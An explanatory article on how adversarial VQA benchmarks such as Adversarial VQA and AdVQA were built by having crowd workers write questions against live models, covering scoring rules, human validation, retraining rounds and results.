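# Writing questions against a live AI model while keeping them easy for people

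## How a live model is used to write test questions, and why people must be able to answer them

A benchmark is a set of test questions with recorded correct answers (the answer key), which researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Normally people write all the questions first and the systems answer them later. Some research groups instead have a person write questions while an AI model, the live model, answers each one on the spot, and they keep the questions that the model gets wrong. Other people must be able to answer the questions the group keeps. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented a public web platform for this work and described its aim as finding examples that a model will misclassify "but that another person will not".

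Researchers developed the method on text tasks such as reading comprehension and hate speech detection. In 2021 two groups applied it to questions about images. Li, Lei and colleagues did so in *Adversarial VQA*, and Sheng, Singh and colleagues did so in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, whose dataset has the confusingly similar name AdVQA.

### Visual question answering and a test that wore out

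Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a free-form question about an image. In one example from Sheng and colleagues, a photograph shows cats and a television. Three models all correctly answered 2 to the question "How many cats are in the image?", which comes from VQA v2, the standard test of the time. A person working against a live model wrote another question about the photograph, "What brand is the tv?" One model answered Sony and two answered Samsung. The set is an LG, and a person presumably reads the name off it.

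VQA v2 was made to fix a flaw in an earlier dataset, VQA. For that dataset, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, paid crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for a fee) to write some 614,000 questions about 204,721 photographs. Models did well on these questions partly by answering without using the photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87 percent. For as many questions as they could, they found a second, similar photograph for which the same question has a different answer. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million pairs of image and question. The strongest model they tried, trained on the old data, scored 60 percent on the old questions and 54 percent on the new ones.

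Five years later, that room for improvement was gone. In *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2021) report the leaderboard from November 2021. People scored 80.83, the winner of that year's challenge 79.34, a model called SimVLM 80.34, and their own system, AliceMind-MMU, 81.26. Once the best systems score within a point or two of people, a fixed test can show little further progress, and any gain may reflect familiarity with the test more than skill at the task. The same had happened with text benchmarks. Kiela and colleagues recall that GLUE, a collection of language tasks that its designers thought were too hard for the methods of the day, lasted about a year.

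The average also obscured weaknesses in particular skills. Yan and colleagues sorted a sample of 1,000 questions by the ability each required. On the 74 that required reading text in the picture, their system scored 52 and people scored 77. So a system could exceed the human average overall while falling about 25 points short in a skill that most adults have. A writer testing questions on a live model would find that weakness quickly and keep asking about it.

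### What "human accuracy" means in numbers

People often give different answers to the same question about an image, so Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers per question, none of them from the person who wrote it. A candidate answer then earns

score = min(number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1)

An answer earns more credit for each person who gave it, up to a maximum of 1 when three out of ten people did. Before scoring, the program makes all answers lowercase, turns number words into digits and drops articles, so that "Six" and "6" match. VQA's *Results Format Overview* lists these and other steps.

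Sheng and colleagues print the ten raw answers to one of their questions, "How many people can be seen in the room?" Five people said 6, three said 7, one said 5 and one said 8. The official program leaves out each person in turn, uses the formula to score the candidate answer against the other nine, and averages the ten results. If the candidate answer is 7, seven of the ten groups of nine still include all three people who said 7, and each gives a score of 1. The other three groups include only two of those people and each gives a score of 2/3, so the average is 0.9.

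| Answer | People who gave it | Simple formula | Official average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 3 | 100% | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 33% | 30% |
| 8 | 1 | 33% | 30% |
| anything else | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Human accuracy can be estimated from the same data. Li and colleagues, for instance, draw one person's answer, score it against the other nine, and repeat. On the question about the room, a person who said 6 matches four others and scores 1. A person who said 7 matches two others and scores 2/3. The two people who said 5 and 8 match nobody and score 0. The average over all ten is (5 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = 70 percent.

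A model that answers 6 therefore gets 100 percent on a question where "human accuracy" is 70, because the model matches the largest group, while the human figure includes everyone who did not. A model that answers 7 gets 90 percent, although 6 and 7 cannot both be right. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, object that this scoring disregards the majority. They also point out that even a perfect model cannot reach 100 percent over a whole dataset, because on some questions too few people agree on any answer.

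People lose points on VQA v2 for differences in wording as well as for mistakes, so their score of about 81 does not mean they get one question in five wrong. Jolly and colleagues found that all ten people gave the same answer to only 33 percent of VQA v2 questions, and much of the disagreement was about wording. When asked what was on a stovetop in one AdVQA picture, four people wrote "kettle", two "tea kettle" and two "teapot". On the VQA v2 leaderboard, people score 95 on yes/no questions and 68 on open-ended questions, whose answers are not yes, no or a number. AliceMind-MMU beat people only on the open-ended questions, with 73. It was behind them on yes/no questions and well behind on numbers. Some of its lead on open-ended questions probably came from choosing the most common word.

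### The loop

Details differ from project to project, but the procedure has five steps.

1. The writer looks at an image and types a question about it.
2. The live model answers within moments, and the writer sees the answer.
3. The writer judges the answer. Li and colleagues offered three choices: "definitely correct", "definitely wrong" and "not sure".
4. If the model was right, the writer tries another question. If it was wrong, the writer submits the question.
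5. Other people, who had no part in writing the question, check it or answer it themselves.

A writer might first ask how many cats are in the photograph, see the model answer "2", and then ask what brand the television is.

A fooling question is one that the live model answered wrongly. After step 4 it is only claimed, because only the writer has said that the model was wrong, and the writer may earn a bonus for saying so. After step 5 it is validated. One person's reading of a picture is not very reliable, even when nobody has a reason to cheat. When Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2, a worker picked each second photograph because the answer to the question seemed different from the answer for the first. Ten new workers then answered the question about the second photograph, and in about 9 percent of cases their most common answer was the same as for the first.

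The loop produces a dataset, and the share of attempts that fool the model indicates how weak it is. But collecting questions against particular models, as *Adversarial VQA* and AdVQA both did, has a built-in bias. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) lists what can go wrong: the questions depend on how one model or set of models happens to behave, rare situations take up too much of the data, and writers may repeatedly exploit the same few weaknesses.

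### Attacks by program

Computer scientists had been fooling models for years before this, mostly with programs. One well-known technique changes a model's answer about an image by adding pixel noise too faint for a person to notice. Another swaps words in a question for near-synonyms until the answer changes. Both slightly alter an existing example, whereas a person working with a live model writes a new question and can ask about anything in the picture, such as small print or a half-hidden figure in the background.

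Li and colleagues ran three of the text programs on existing VQA questions and compared the results with those of their human writers. Textfooler, which replaces words with synonyms, needed 39.5 tries on average and fooled the model 1.4 percent of the time. Sears, which rephrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back, fooled it 11.6 percent of the time. Sememe+PSO reached 88.6 percent, but it works only on questions of more than ten words, which excluded 94.8 percent of the questions. The human writers averaged 1.6 tries, with a validated rate of 38.1 percent. The comparison is loose because the programs altered existing questions, while the people wrote new ones about other images.

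The defects that Li and colleagues found in the programs' output are more directly relevant to the rule about people. A swapped word can change the right answer, making the old answer key wrong. The model's new answer may differ from the old one and still be correct. Two words with similar dictionary meanings may not both fit the picture. For example, "skylight" is a poor substitute for "window" if the window is in a wall. A person therefore still has to check the question against the image.

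### Three things a model's error can mean

Question writers were told to keep questions easy for people even before they worked with live models. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues asked crowd workers to imagine a smart robot and stump it with a question that "any human can easily answer while looking at the scene". The workers had to guess what the robot would find hard. With a live model, writers can see whether a question stumps it. They still can't tell from the model's response whether people would find the question easy, and trying to beat the model gives them some incentive to overlook that requirement.

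People must be able to answer the questions because the test is meant to expose a gap between people and models. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) describes the ideal question for such a test as one that is much easier for a human than for a model. If people also fail a question, it shows no such gap, and the model's error could have other explanations.

The model may be weak at something people do well. The television is a plausible example, since three models named the wrong brand even though the brand is legible. The method is meant to collect errors of this kind.

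A question may also have a good answer that most people do not know. Agrawal and colleagues asked workers how old someone would have to be to answer various VQA questions. The workers judged most of the questions suitable for children, but they thought 5.5 percent needed an adult, including "Is this a Flemish bricklaying pattern?" People may also fail to answer a question because it takes too much effort, such as counting the sheep in a crowded field. A model that fails on such questions may be no worse than the average person.

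In the remaining case, the question itself is flawed. It may have no single right answer, assume something false about the picture, or come with a wrong answer key. Sheng and colleagues gave their checkers the example "What is the person doing?" for a picture with nobody in it, or with several people doing different things. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, found VQA v2 questions that seemed deliberately ambiguous, written to stump the imagined robot. People answered "Where are the baby elephants?" with "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad". All three answers are true, but a model that gives a fourth true answer scores zero.

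Low agreement among people does not show which case a question belongs to. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked crowd workers why people's answers differed on some 45,000 image questions. Each question had ten answers that were not all identical, and the researchers counted a reason if at least two of five workers chose it. Ambiguity was a reason for 81 percent of the questions. Different levels of detail ("plane" and "Boeing") were a reason for 73 percent and synonyms for 68 percent, often on the same questions, but these two are mostly harmless. About 12 percent of the VQA v2 questions counted as difficult.

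The scores can show which questions people and models both get wrong, and a later section gives the probability argument for suspecting that those questions are faulty. A collector who keeps only questions that people find easy removes most faulty questions without having to diagnose them. This also removes sound but hard questions, which is a small loss in a test of everyday vision but a large one in a test of expert knowledge.

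Collectors have more often said that people must be able to answer their questions than measured whether they can. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* found in 2023 that most tasks on the Dynabench platform had no reported human performance, and named AdVQA as an exception.

### Which people

"People" has so far mostly meant crowd workers, but other groups can fill this role. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022) describes a 2022 Dynabench competition in which a team of linguists wrote questions that competent human speakers had to be able to answer. Trivia contests use practised quiz players, and tests of advanced science use specialists. *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016) points out that a question's difficulty depends as much on who or what is answering as on the question.

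On 70 VQA v2 questions that called for specialized recognition, such as identifying the breed of a dog or the period of a piece of furniture, Yan and colleagues report scores of 68 for their system and 60 for crowd workers. An antique dealer would presumably do better than either on the furniture. A question about the period of a chair is too hard to keep if crowd workers set the standard, but it is easy if dealers do, and a model that misses it has then shown a weakness.

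## Adversarial VQA: three rounds of question writing and retraining

For Adversarial VQA, Li and colleagues collected about 243,000 questions on 37,900 images from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk over three rounds. After each of the first two rounds, they retrained the live models on the new questions to make them harder to fool, but the next writers fooled them just as easily.

### From a typed question to a test question

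Each question writer saw an image and had up to five tries to trick what the task page called a "smart VQA robot". If the verdict on the robot's answer was "definitely correct" or "not sure", the writer had to think of another question. If it was "definitely wrong", the writer typed in the right answer and was done with the image. One question from round 1 was "What company is on the back of the referee?", which a person answers by picking out the referee and reading the name on the shirt.

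Three workers wrote questions about each image. Li and colleagues allowed any objective question about the image that had an exact answer. They also reviewed each worker's questions and removed those that repeated a pattern.

If the writer had chosen "definitely wrong", nine other workers then answered the question and said whether they thought their answer was correct (yes, maybe or no). Together with the writer's own answer, this gave the ten answers needed to compute the VQA score. In their supplement, Li and colleagues sort all the questions into five classes.

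| Class | What happened | Where the question went |
|---|---|---|
| A | The writer marked the model "definitely correct" | Training only |
| B | The writer was "not sure" | Dropped |
| C | The writer marked the model "definitely wrong", but more than three checkers gave the model's answer | Training only |
| D | The writer marked the model "definitely wrong", but no two checkers agreed | Dropped |
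| E | The writer marked the model "definitely wrong", and at least two checkers agreed with each other | Training, validation or test |

Developers use the validation set to choose between versions of a model. Li and colleagues divided class E by image, so that no test image also appears in training. They used questions from classes A and C only if the image belonged to the training portion. The training set contained about 69,000 questions that fooled the live model and 73,000 that it had probably answered correctly.

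The bar for the test set is low. Only two of nine checkers have to give the same answer, and it need not be the writer's. A question can also stay when most of the ten people were unsure of their answers, because Li and colleagues removed a question for low confidence only if it also had no agreement. Even if exactly three checkers give the same answer as the live model, the question can stay in class E as a fooling question, although the VQA score would award the model 90 percent or more.

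Li and colleagues calculated that someone who always gave the best-scoring answer would get 93.21 on the test set, 6.79 points short of a perfect score. That person would lose at least a third of the credit on any question where only two people agreed, so such questions can make up at most about a fifth of the test set. On more than 60 percent of the questions, nearly all ten people were confident in their answers, and people agreed more often when they were confident.

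### The retraining cycle

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had introduced the retraining cycle in *Adversarial NLI*, with a text dataset called ANLI. They collected examples that fooled the model, added most of them to its training data and set the rest aside as a test. Then they retrained the model and had writers try to fool the new version. The cycle can repeat indefinitely, because a model that solves one test can serve as the live model for the next.

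The task in ANLI is natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The writer received a passage and one of these labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the name of the goose, which follows from the passage, but the model chose "neither". Two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

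In the first round, the writers used Wikipedia passages and wrote against the model BERT. For the second, Nie and colleagues switched to a stronger model, RoBERTa, and added the first round's examples to its training data. They trained several copies and picked one at random for each attempt, so writers could not rely on the quirks of a single copy. For the third round, they retrained RoBERTa and added passages from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles.

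The validated error rate fell from 18.3 percent in round 1 to 8.1 percent in round 2. In round 3 it was 8.6 percent overall and 6.9 percent on Wikipedia passages alone. The average number of tries on Wikipedia passages rose from 3.4 to 6.4 to 7.4 over the three rounds. So the live model became harder to fool, although switching from BERT to RoBERTa after round 1 must account for some of the improvement.

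Li and colleagues used the same three models throughout: LXMERT, UNITER-B and UNITER-L. All three had learned from large collections of images with text before training on VQA. LXMERT first processes the image and the question separately, while UNITER, which comes in a base size (B) and a large size (L), processes them together. The program chose one model at random for each question, for the same reason that Nie and colleagues used several copies.

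At the start of round 1, the models had trained only on VQA v2 and on questions from Visual Genome, another image dataset. The writers saw images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web pictures. For round 2, Li and colleagues added the first round's training questions to the models' training data and used new pictures from the same collection. For round 3, they also added the second round's training questions, and they combined the web pictures with film frames and user-generated images from the Fakeddit dataset.

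### Why the models did not become harder to fool

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tried | 93,100 | 70,400 | 79,500 |
| Claimed error rate | 48.9% | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| Validated error rate | 35.2% | 49.0% | 34.4% |
| Average tries | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Seconds per validated fooling question | 71.0 | 54.2 | 57.3 |

Writers needed fewer than two tries on average in every round, and the median was one. They also became faster. If retraining had worked as intended, they would have needed more tries and more time, and the error rate would have fallen.

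Li and colleagues give different counts for rounds 1 and 2 in their text and in their table of statistics. The figures above come from the table. The text lists 38,700 validated questions for round 1, which would be 42 percent of the attempts instead of 35 and would make the rise between rounds 1 and 2 only about half as large. It lists 23,500 for round 2, apparently the training portion alone.

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the higher error rate in round 2. The retrained models may not have been much stronger, or the writers may have become better at finding the models' weaknesses. Li and colleagues suspect that the writers learned faster than the models did. The faster times are consistent with this explanation, which would require many of the same workers to have returned.

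Li and colleagues attribute the drop in the error rate in round 3 to the film frames, which mostly show people, as the photographs in VQA v2 often do. UNITER-B's scores fit this explanation. Before any adversarial training, it scored 23.3 on round 3 questions about film frames and 19.6 on those about Fakeddit images. Writers also chose "not sure" more often in round 3, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the task was getting harder. "Not sure" verdicts do not count as errors, so they would lower the error rate even if the models had not improved.

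ANLI's validated error rate over its three rounds was 9.5 percent, compared with 38.1 percent for Adversarial VQA. Some of the difference comes from the tasks, since a model that guesses in natural language inference is right a third of the time, while the models attacked in Adversarial VQA choose from more than 3,000 possible answers.

Differences in checking probably matter as well. Checkers confirmed about half of the model errors that ANLI's writers claimed, compared with three quarters in Adversarial VQA. ANLI's checkers had to choose one of three labels, and Nie and colleagues discarded the example if the checkers and the writer could not agree. In Adversarial VQA, two matching answers out of nine were enough.

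### What the models learned from the new questions

The following table shows UNITER-B's scores on each round's test questions after different amounts of training. An asterisk means the model had the same training data as the version the writers attacked in that round.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 and Visual Genome | 17.91* | 18.55 | 20.17 |
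| the same, plus round 1 | 22.94 | 17.36* | 20.61 |
| the same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 24.76 | 23.86 | 18.73* |
| the same, plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 24.93 | 23.92 | 23.27 |

Training on a round's questions raised scores on that round's test by about 5 points but did not help on the next round's test. On the round 3 test, UNITER-B scored 20.17 with no adversarial training, 18.73 after training on adversarial questions from rounds 1 and 2, and 23.27 when its training also included round 3 questions.

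The drop to 18.73 does not show that the training made UNITER-B worse. Writers in round 3 kept questions that fooled a model trained on rounds 1 and 2, so a model with that training is bound to do badly on them. The writers did not choose questions to fool a version without that training. This selection puts the trained UNITER-B at only a partial disadvantage, because it was the live model for about a third of the questions.

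Li and colleagues tested four models that no question writer had attacked, which gives a fairer comparison. BUTD is an older model from before large-scale pretraining, ClipBERT processes images differently, and VILLA-B and VILLA-L were trained with small disturbances added to their inputs. Training on rounds 1 and 2 helped only slightly with later questions, raising the models' scores on round 3 by between 0.2 and 1.1 points. Adding round 3's own questions raised them by another 1.5 to 2.6 points.

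A further experiment separates the effect of new questions from that of new images. Li and colleagues trained UNITER-B on the questions from rounds 1 and 2 and the round 3 questions about web pictures, then tested it on the round 3 questions about Fakeddit images and film frames. Compared with no adversarial training, this raised its score from 19.6 to 22.6 on Fakeddit and from 23.3 to 27.4 on film frames. The model had not been trained on either kind of image, so it must have learned something about the questions or their answers.

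Adding easier questions to the training data made little difference. When Li and colleagues trained UNITER-B only on validated fooling questions, it scored 25.6, 22.8 and 23.6 on the three validation sets. Adding the questions from classes A and C almost doubled the data, and the scores were then 26.9, 22.8 and 24.4. Li and colleagues conclude that a model gains little robustness from questions it can already answer, and that adding data is not an effective defence by itself.

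They contrast this with ANLI, where they say extra data greatly improved robustness. Some of ANLI's figures show less improvement than that suggests. BERT, which writers tried to fool only in the first round, scored 28.8 percent on the third round's test with ordinary training. Training on the first two rounds raised this to 33.4, the level of guessing, and adding the third round's data raised it to 46.1. Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the statements alone, without the passages, and it scored 42.8 on that test, compared with 44.4 for the full model. Much of the gain could therefore come from patterns in how the writers phrased their statements. In both datasets, the clear improvement came from training on examples from the same round as the test.

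### Answering without the image

Li and colleagues ran a similar check on Adversarial VQA by training versions of UNITER-B that received the question but no image. With all the training data, UNITER-B scored 72.7 on VQA v2 with images and 46.2 without. On round 3 of Adversarial VQA, it scored 23.3 with images and 22.8 without.

| Training data | Image? | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
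|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 and Visual Genome | yes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 20.2 |
| VQA v2 and Visual Genome | no | 17.8 | 17.0 | 21.3 |
| All, including Adversarial VQA | yes | 24.9 | 23.9 | 23.3 |
| All, including Adversarial VQA | no | 19.8 | 20.8 | 22.8 |

Since both versions score so low, the wording of the questions does not give away the answers. The small difference between the versions is harder to interpret, because writers threw out every question for which the live model had used the image successfully. For the models with ordinary training, a small difference is partly a result of that selection. After training on all three rounds, UNITER-B gained about 5 points from the image on round 1, 3 on round 2 and half a point on round 3. By then, much of what it had learned was probably which answers are common. One possibility Li and colleagues mention is that more counting questions have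 an answer other than 2, the most frequent number in VQA v2.

They also tested whether unfamiliar answer frequencies were the main obstacle. Another group had developed a remedy on VQA-CP, a dataset that deliberately gives its training and test questions different common answers. The remedy discourages a model from giving the recorded answer when the right image is replaced with a random one. It raised BUTD's score on VQA-CP from 40.6 to 44.0, but on Adversarial VQA it lowered BUTD's score by 0.1 points and UNITER-B's by 0.3. Evidently, a model that knew how often each answer occurs would still get most of these questions wrong.

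### How people did on the same questions

The best model in the study, VILLA-B with all the training data, scored 26.08 on the test set. Li and colleagues estimate human performance at 78.15. On VQA v2, VILLA-B scored 74.28 and people about 81. People therefore scored only about 3 points lower on the questions written against the models than on ordinary ones, while VILLA-B scored 48 points lower.

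The fixed list of answers explains a little of the gap. About 12 percent of the validated questions have an answer outside the VQA v2 list, so a model restricted to that list cannot get them right. But a model that always chose the best answer from the list would still score 79.28, three times VILLA-B's score. Model size did not help much either, as UNITER-L, with all the training data, scored only 2 points higher than BUTD.

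Human performance rose over the three rounds, from 75.1 to 78.8 to 81.2, so the writers were apparently not making their questions harder for people in order to beat the retrained models. Some of the rise may be due to questions with a number as the answer, which grew from 23 to 36 percent of the total. People who count the same objects have no synonyms to choose between, so their answers are more likely to match.

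With an average human score of 78, a good many questions could still be faulty. The score doesn't show how many, because it mixes differences in wording with real disagreement. Li and colleagues also calculated it from the same ten answers they had used to decide which questions to keep. Dropping the questions on which no two checkers agreed raised the score somewhat. Using answers from a new group of people would have been a stricter test.

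### What the writers asked about

Li and colleagues sorted 300 questions from each round by what a person needs to do to answer them. A question can belong to several categories.

| The question involves | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 23.3% | 30.0% | 35.3% |
| Reading text in the image | 10.7% | 22.7% | 13.0% |
| Relations between objects | 8.3% | 27.7% | 28.3% |
| Common sense | 17.3% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
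| Small objects | 13.3% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| Partly hidden objects | 14.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

Counting was the most common approach in every round. The objects were mostly normal-sized and in plain view in round 1, but later they were often small or partly hidden. Questions about relations more than tripled after round 1, as writers began to identify objects by describing their surroundings, for example "What is the woman closest to the camera holding in her hand?" Questions that required reading text peaked in round 2, which Li and colleagues attribute to more of the images happening to contain text.

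These percentages cover only the questions that succeeded. Identifying which type was hardest for the models would also require knowing how often writers tried each type and failed. Writers who discover that counting questions work will keep asking them, so their share will grow even if the models are no worse at counting than at reading text.

Some of the questions are also hard for reasons unrelated to vision. In round 3, one writer asked "How many natural satellites are in the sky?" Anyone can count the moons in a picture, but some people would get this question wrong because they don't know that a moon is a natural satellite. A model that gets it wrong might have failed at either counting or vocabulary. "Is the egg yolk cooked?" comes closer to being easy for people, since it requires only ordinary kitchen experience.

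### Models that nobody attacked

Other models did about as badly on the questions as the attacked ones, which suggests that the writers had found more than the quirks of LXMERT and UNITER. With only ordinary training, the three attacked models scored between 18.8 and 20.6 on the whole test set. Among the other models, BUTD and VILLA-B each scored 19.7, VILLA-L scored 20.4 and ClipBERT scored 21.2. ClipBERT's score is the strongest evidence, because ClipBERT learns directly from raw images, while the attacked models work from the output of a separate program that picks out objects.

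Transfer was therefore almost complete among these models. However, they were all built within the same few years and trained on VQA v2, so they may well have had the same weaknesses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of live models was narrow. Faulty questions would also produce this pattern, since a wrong answer key lowers every model's score, but the human score makes it unlikely that faulty questions explain most of it.

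Sheng and colleagues found the same weakness in AdVQA, where UNITER scored between 25 and 27 on questions written against a different model. Later models have done better on such questions, though still far worse than on ordinary ones. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) reported that PaliGemma scored 86 on VQA v2 and about 50 on AdVQA.

### Other robustness tests and attacks by program

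Li and colleagues also tested whether adding Adversarial VQA to UNITER-B's training made the model more reliable on several existing tests. Its score rose from 64.6 to 65.4 on VQA-Rephrasings, where the same question is worded in different ways. It gained 0.6 and 1.4 points on two tests that combine or negate yes/no questions, and 1.1 points on a test of whether a model that answers a reasoning question can also answer the simpler questions behind it.

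Two more tests remove an object from the image and check whether the model's answer changes when it should not, or changes in the wrong way. UNITER-B's rate of inconsistent answers fell from 40.0 to 38.4 percent when the object was irrelevant to the question, and stayed at 8.4 percent when it was relevant. All these gains are small, but the model's VQA v2 score stayed at 72.7.

Models were also much less accurate on questions that people wrote from scratch than on existing questions altered by programs. Li and colleagues ran such programs on the questions for 5,000 images. The model's accuracy was 69.1 percent on the original questions, 67.8 percent after Textfooler's changes and 63.0 percent after Sears's changes. Similar models scored about 20 percent on the questions that people wrote.

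Only Sememe+PSO had a comparable effect. It reduced accuracy from 84.9 to 12.5 percent, but only on the few questions long enough for it. Most questions in Adversarial VQA have four to ten words, which is too short for this program. It also took 36 tries per question.

### The cycle since 2021

ANLI's last round was still difficult years after the models it was written against had become obsolete. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). None scored above 70 percent on that round, although some reached 80 to 90 percent on other inference tests. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, which may have lowered their scores.

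Two years later, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six instruction-trained open models with about 4 to 30 billion parameters in *The ROI of Small Examples*. The models' best scores ranged from 50 to 67 out of 100. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the round may be much easier for those.

Difficulty that lasts this long can come from hard examples or from disputed labels. A linguist who examined 500 examples per round for Nie and colleagues considered only 3 to 4 percent ambiguous or debatable, far too few to explain a shortfall of 30 points. Madaan and colleagues looked at 40 answers that the largest Llama model got wrong on MNLI, an older dataset written without a live model, and found some room for interpretation in every case. They did not examine ANLI in this way. It would be worth doing, since disputed labels make up a larger share of the remaining errors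 as models get better.

Today a second model can write the questions instead of a person. Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *VisionPsy-Nano*, wanted to improve a small model that answers questions about images on a phone. A larger model, the teacher, writes several questions about each image, aimed at known weaknesses of the small model. The small model answers, and the teacher checks the answers against the image. After each round, the teacher groups the recent failures and rewrites its list of weaknesses. The program also chooses more images from the sources on which the small model fails most often. It makes about a third of its choices without regard to failure rate, to avoid focusing too much on one problem.

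Hashmi and colleagues then trained the small model on material aimed at these weaknesses, which worked better than the same amount of general training data in all four areas they tested. They measured the benefit on standard benchmarks. Li and colleagues instead had new people write questions against the retrained models, which is a harder test of whether a weakness is gone.

No crowd workers check the teacher's new training questions. The teacher may write a question only if the image fully determines the answer, such as a printed word or a visible position. It then answers the question several more times from the image alone, and the program discards the question if the answers differ. This check doesn't catch questions that the teacher misreads the same way every time.

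## AdVQA: one fixed model and three stages of human checking

Sheng and colleagues had crowd workers write every AdVQA question against one model, MoViE+MCAN, without retraining it. They suggested using newer models in later rounds but did not run any, so AdVQA can't show whether training makes a model harder to fool. Its strength is that other people checked each question, first by judging it and then by answering it.

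Sheng and colleagues released the first version of the dataset in June 2021 with 28,522 questions. The version they published at the NeurIPS conference later that year has 46,807 questions and somewhat different scores. The figures below are from the NeurIPS version unless marked otherwise.

### Writing the questions

Sheng and colleagues collected the questions on Kiela and colleagues' platform, Dynabench, which also hosts the resulting benchmarks. Kiela and two others worked on both projects. Kiela and colleagues had argued that the validated error rate is a particularly good measure of a model.

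The live model, MoViE+MCAN, had won the 2020 VQA challenge. It combines two earlier systems, MCAN and MoViE, the second of which came out of research on counting objects. The photographs came from COCO, as did those in VQA v2, but the model had not trained on these particular ones. Only the questions in AdVQA were of a new kind, unlike in Adversarial VQA.

Sheng and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 percent. Each worker looked through 11 examples of valid and invalid questions and then had to pass a quiz. Those who failed got an explanation and a second try.

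A writer kept asking about an image until the model gave a wrong answer or the writer had tried ten questions. After three failed attempts to fool the model, the writer could skip the image. Writers could enlarge any part of the image with a digital magnifier. They earned a bonus only if two other workers confirmed that the question was valid and had fooled the model.

### Checking the questions

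In the second stage, two new workers saw the image, the question and the model's answer. They judged whether the answer was correct and whether the question was valid, and a third worker settled any disagreement. A question went forward only if at least two people considered it valid.

Sheng and colleagues counted a question as valid if the image was both necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" fails the first condition because nobody needs the image to answer it. The question about what "the person" is doing in a picture of several people fails the second because the image doesn't settle the answer. When Sheng and colleagues examined 50 of the final questions, they found five that required outside knowledge, so the checkers cannot have applied the second condition very strictly.

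This stage does not test whether people can answer the question. A checker can see that "tennis racket" is wrong without being able to name the object in the player's hand. Seeing the model's answer may also influence how the checker interprets the picture.

The third stage deals with both problems. Ten different people answered each question. They could tick a box marked "unanswerable" if the question was ambiguous or impossible to answer, though they were told to use it sparingly. They occasionally received a test question with a known, unambiguous answer, and anyone who failed three of these lost access to the task.

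Finally, Sheng and colleagues randomly sampled two validated questions for each validation image and one for each test image, to balance the contributions of different writers. The sampling reduced 75,571 questions to 46,807 and did not take into account how well people had agreed on the answers.

### How easily the writers fooled the model

| | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Total attempts | 75,669 | 208,932 |
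| Claimed error rate | 43.71% | 40.94% |
| Validated error rate | 37.69% | 36.17% |
| Claims that checkers rejected | about 1 in 7 | about 1 in 9 |
| Tries per validated question, mean and median | 5.25 and 4 | 5.33 and 4 |
| Seconds per validated question, mean and median | 226 and 167 | 203 and 107 |

Checkers rejected a larger share of the claims in Adversarial VQA and ANLI. The lower rate in AdVQA may be due to the quiz and the bonus rule. It may also be due to the checkers' easier job, since they only had to agree that one given answer was wrong.

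The counts in this table are inconsistent. At 5.33 tries each, 75,571 validated questions would have taken about 400,000 tries, almost twice the total that Sheng and colleagues report. The first version has the same problem. The total probably leaves out some failed tries. If so, the writers succeeded on fewer than one try in five, and the 36 percent error rate overstates how easy the model was to fool.

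This affects the comparison with Adversarial VQA, where the validated error rate was about the same but writers needed only 1.6 tries on average. Measured by tries, MoViE+MCAN was about three times as hard to fool. The photographs were of a kind familiar to the model, which may have helped.

### What people and models scored

| Who or what answered | VQA v2 | AdVQA, first version | AdVQA, published |
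|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 91.18 | 89.01 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the live model | 73.58 | 10.33 | 13.89 |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained again with other seeds | 69.81 | 26.64 | 30.02 |
| UNITER, large | 73.58 | 26.94 | 29.66 |
| VisualBERT | 70.40 | 28.70 | 31.96 |
| UniT | 64.34 | 28.15 | 32.12 |
| M4C, which can read text | 67.66 | 33.52 | 36.57 |
| BERT, which never sees the image | 43.59 | 26.90 | 30.24 |
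| Commonest answer for each question type | not given | 27.39 | 31.86 |

People did better on the questions that had fooled the model than on ordinary ones. The gap was 8 points on the test images and 4 on the validation images, where people scored 88.46 on AdVQA and 84.73 on VQA v2. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the writers may have asked more specific questions because they had to decide whether the model was definitely wrong. AdVQA questions are longer, averaging 8.1 words compared with 6.3 in VQA v2, often because they specify which person or object is meant. Sheng and colleagues also mention chance and differences in procedure as possible causes of the higher scores.

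The last row of the table comes from a rule that ignores the image and the wording of the question. It answers "no" to every yes/no question, "2" to every question about a number and "unanswerable" to everything else. Most models that use the image scored between 27 and 32, and this rule matched or beat most of them.

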